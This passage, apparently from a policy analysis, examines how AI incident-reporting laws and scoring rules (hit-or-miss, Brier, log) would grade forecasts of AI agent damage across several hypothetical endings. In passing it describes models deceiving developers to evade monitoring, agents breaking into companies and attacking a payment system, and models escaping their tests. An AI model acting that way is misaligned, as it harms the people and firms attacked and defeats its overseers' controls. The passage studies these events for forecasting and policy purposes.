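- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

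Only the last of these can apply when no harm has occurred. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. On the natural reading, a developer would not have to report that its agent had caused $0.9 billion of damage if nobody was hurt. It would also not have to report the attack on the payment system, unless the agents had deceived it as well. Without these reports, the official record would look the same as in a year without incidents.

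Reporting laws can miss a lot, as they did in the summer of 2026. California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief says that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies that their agents had broken into. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses. It also recommends that developers keep specified data and make agents easier to identify, which would help a judge in the disputed cases.

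New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of an incident but gives developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so a report would not settle a dispute about the cause.

Neither California nor New York lets the public read the reports. California exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions lawmakers receive may have trade secrets removed. Both states will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A judge who read that California had reviewed three incidents could not tell which companies were involved or how much damage the incidents caused.

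The OECD uses broader definitions, calling an event an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard if any of these could plausibly lead to such harm. The payment-system attack would be a hazard, and the $0.9 billion loss would be an incident. The OECD's public monitor relies on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, another public collection, takes reports from anyone and accepts events that nearly caused harm.

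| Source | Must companies report near misses? | Are reports public? | What could look like a change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only some cases of deception | No, only yearly summaries | Lawmakers widen the definition |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only some cases of deception | No, only yearly summaries | Reporting begins in January 2027 |
| US federal guidance | No, but it invites them to | They go to three agencies | More companies take part |
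| OECD monitor | No, but it includes hazards | Yes | Journalists cover AI more closely |
| AI Incident Database | No, but it accepts them | Yes | More people send in reports |

Some of these changes are already under way. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anyone who adds up state reports will therefore see a jump in 2027 even if agents behave as before. They may also count some incidents twice, because a developer has to report them in more than one state. California may also widen its rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November that include more incident reporting, and cited dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped their tests.

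Companies also find more incidents when they start looking. Matias and Zhang note that this happened at other developers after OpenAI's disclosure. Suppose 20 break-ins happen every year, and companies report 4 of them in 2026 and 12 in 2027. The reported number would triple even though the danger hadn't changed.

Hoefer points out that a candid report is also useful to anyone who wants to sue the company, since it may reveal what engineers knew and when. If California's lawsuit makes developers more guarded, the number of reports could instead fall while agents become more dangerous.

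So none of these sources should decide the answer by itself. Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policy. A summary that shows an unexpected incident would give the judges good reason to ask questions, but they need accounts of individual events to apply the criteria. For each event, they should publish when it happened, when someone discovered it and when it became public. Researchers could then distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in discoveries.

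### Ana and Ben in five endings

Ana's forecasts for the three damage thresholds are 50%, 20% and 5%, and Ben's are 10%, 2% and 0.5%. Suppose 2027 could end in one of five ways:

- There is no damage and no precursor.
- Agents cause $0.9 billion of damage.
- Agents cause $2 billion of damage.
- The damage is $2 billion, but a criminal gang may have been steering the agents. The median judge gives a 60% chance that they acted without authorisation.
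- A patch happens to stop the attack on the payment system. The agents' method works in 60 of 100 trials on an unpatched copy.

The judges agree on the amounts in every case. In the disputed case, the organiser records 0.6 for every threshold up to $1 billion. Hit-or-miss grading has no way to use a 0.6, so the tables treat it as a Yes for that purpose. Each cell gives Ana's result first and Ben's second, and lower penalties are better. These are the results for the $1 billion question alone:

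| Ending | Recorded answer | Hit-or-miss | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0 | right / right | 0.04 / 0.0004 | 0.22 / 0.02 |
| $0.9 billion | 0 | right / right | 0.04 / 0.0004 | 0.22 / 0.02 |
| $2 billion | 1 | wrong / wrong | 0.64 / 0.96 | 1.61 / 3.91 |
| $2 billion, disputed cause | 0.6 | wrong / wrong | 0.16 / 0.34 | 1.05 / 2.36 |
| Attack stopped by chance | 0 | right / right | 0.04 / 0.0004 | 0.22 / 0.02 |

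Three very different years produce identical scores, and Ben wins all three. Hit-or-miss grading never separates the two forecasters at all.

The next table uses all three damage thresholds, and the Brier column adds up the penalties across them. The log column uses the probability that each forecaster gave to the band the damage fell in. In the disputed case, it gives 60% of the weight to the band from $1 billion to $10 billion and 40% to the lowest band. Hit-or-miss grading gives Ana's 50% half a mark because it favors neither outcome.

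| Ending | Right answers out of 3 | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 2.5 / 3 | 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.69 / 0.11 |
| $0.9 billion | 2.5 / 2 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 1.20 / 2.53 |
| $2 billion | 1.5 / 1 | 0.89 / 1.77 | 1.90 / 4.20 |
| $2 billion, disputed cause | 1.5 / 1 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 1.42 / 2.56 |
| Attack stopped by chance | 2.5 / 3 | 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.69 / 0.11 |

Ana now wins if the damage is $0.9 billion. But the attack that a patch stopped still looks like a quiet year, because no series of damage thresholds can register an event without damage. Adding the precursor question changes that:

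| Ending | Right answers out of 4 | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 2.5 / 4 | 0.93 / 0.10 | 1.61 / 0.36 |
| $0.9 billion | 3.5 / 2 | 0.33 / 1.30 | 1.20 / 2.53 |
| $2 billion | 2.5 / 1 | 0.93 / 2.26 | 1.90 / 4.20 |
| $2 billion, disputed cause | 2.5 / 1 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 1.78 / 2.66 |
| Attack stopped by chance | 3.5 / 3 | 0.33 / 0.50 | 1.20 / 1.61 |

Ana wins four of the five endings on every measure, but the endings are not equally likely, so the set isn't biased towards people who expect trouble. Ben puts the chance of a year with no precursor at 70%, and Ana puts it at 20%. If Ben is right, most years will end in the first row, where he wins easily.

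The chance escape also favours Ana only slightly, by a factor of 1.5. Ana gave a 30% chance to a precursor followed by less than $0.1 billion of damage (80% minus 50%), and Ben gave it 20% (30% minus 10%). A year without a precursor would favour Ben by a factor of 3.5.

Ana's Brier penalty is much lower in the disputed ending than when agents clearly cause the same damage, but only because a recorded outcome of 0.6 is closer to most of Ana's forecasts than 1 is. So the scores can be compared between forecasters within a row, but not between rows. If the organiser had annulled disputed questions instead, neither forecaster would have received a score on the $1 billion question, even though somebody's agents did $2 billion of damage that year.

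### What the extra questions cost

Forecasters have to read a page of definitions and give four probabilities instead of one. The judges have much more to do, since they may have to examine logs, estimate lost income and commission trials on a copy of a payment system. The results also arrive nine months after the deadline. An organiser could justify this work and delay for a few important subjects, but not for hundreds of questions.

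The four answers all depend on the same events, so they are not independent evidence. Suppose agents cause $2 billion of damage. Ana's probability for what happened, divided by Ben's, is 2.7 on the precursor question, 5 and 10 on the first two thresholds, and 0.95 on the last. An analyst who treated the answers as independent would multiply these ratios and get 127 to 1 in Ana's favour. The correct ratio is only 10 to 1, because Ana gave 15% to damage between $1 billion and $10 billion and Ben gave it 1.5%. The set extracts more information from each year, but it still covers only one year.

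Companies, campaigners and forecasters will also try to influence the thresholds and definitions, because "AI agents caused $1 billion of damage" would make a powerful headline. Borrowing the law's thresholds does not avoid this, since they are political choices too. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) recalls that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Officials may also change the law while a question is open, so an organiser who borrows its wording should copy the text into the criteria instead of linking to it.

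A series of thresholds at least makes lobbying less rewarding. Suppose 60% of a $2 billion loss is lost income, and a company persuades the organiser to leave lost income out of the definition. The counted damage falls to $0.8 billion. If the $1 billion question were the only one, its answer would change from Yes to No and Ben would overtake Ana. Across all three damage thresholds, Ben's Brier penalty falls from 1.77 to 0.81 and Ana's from 0.89 to 0.29, so Ana still wins. To put Ben ahead, the company would also have to get the $0.1 billion question removed, which would be harder to pass off as a technical correction.
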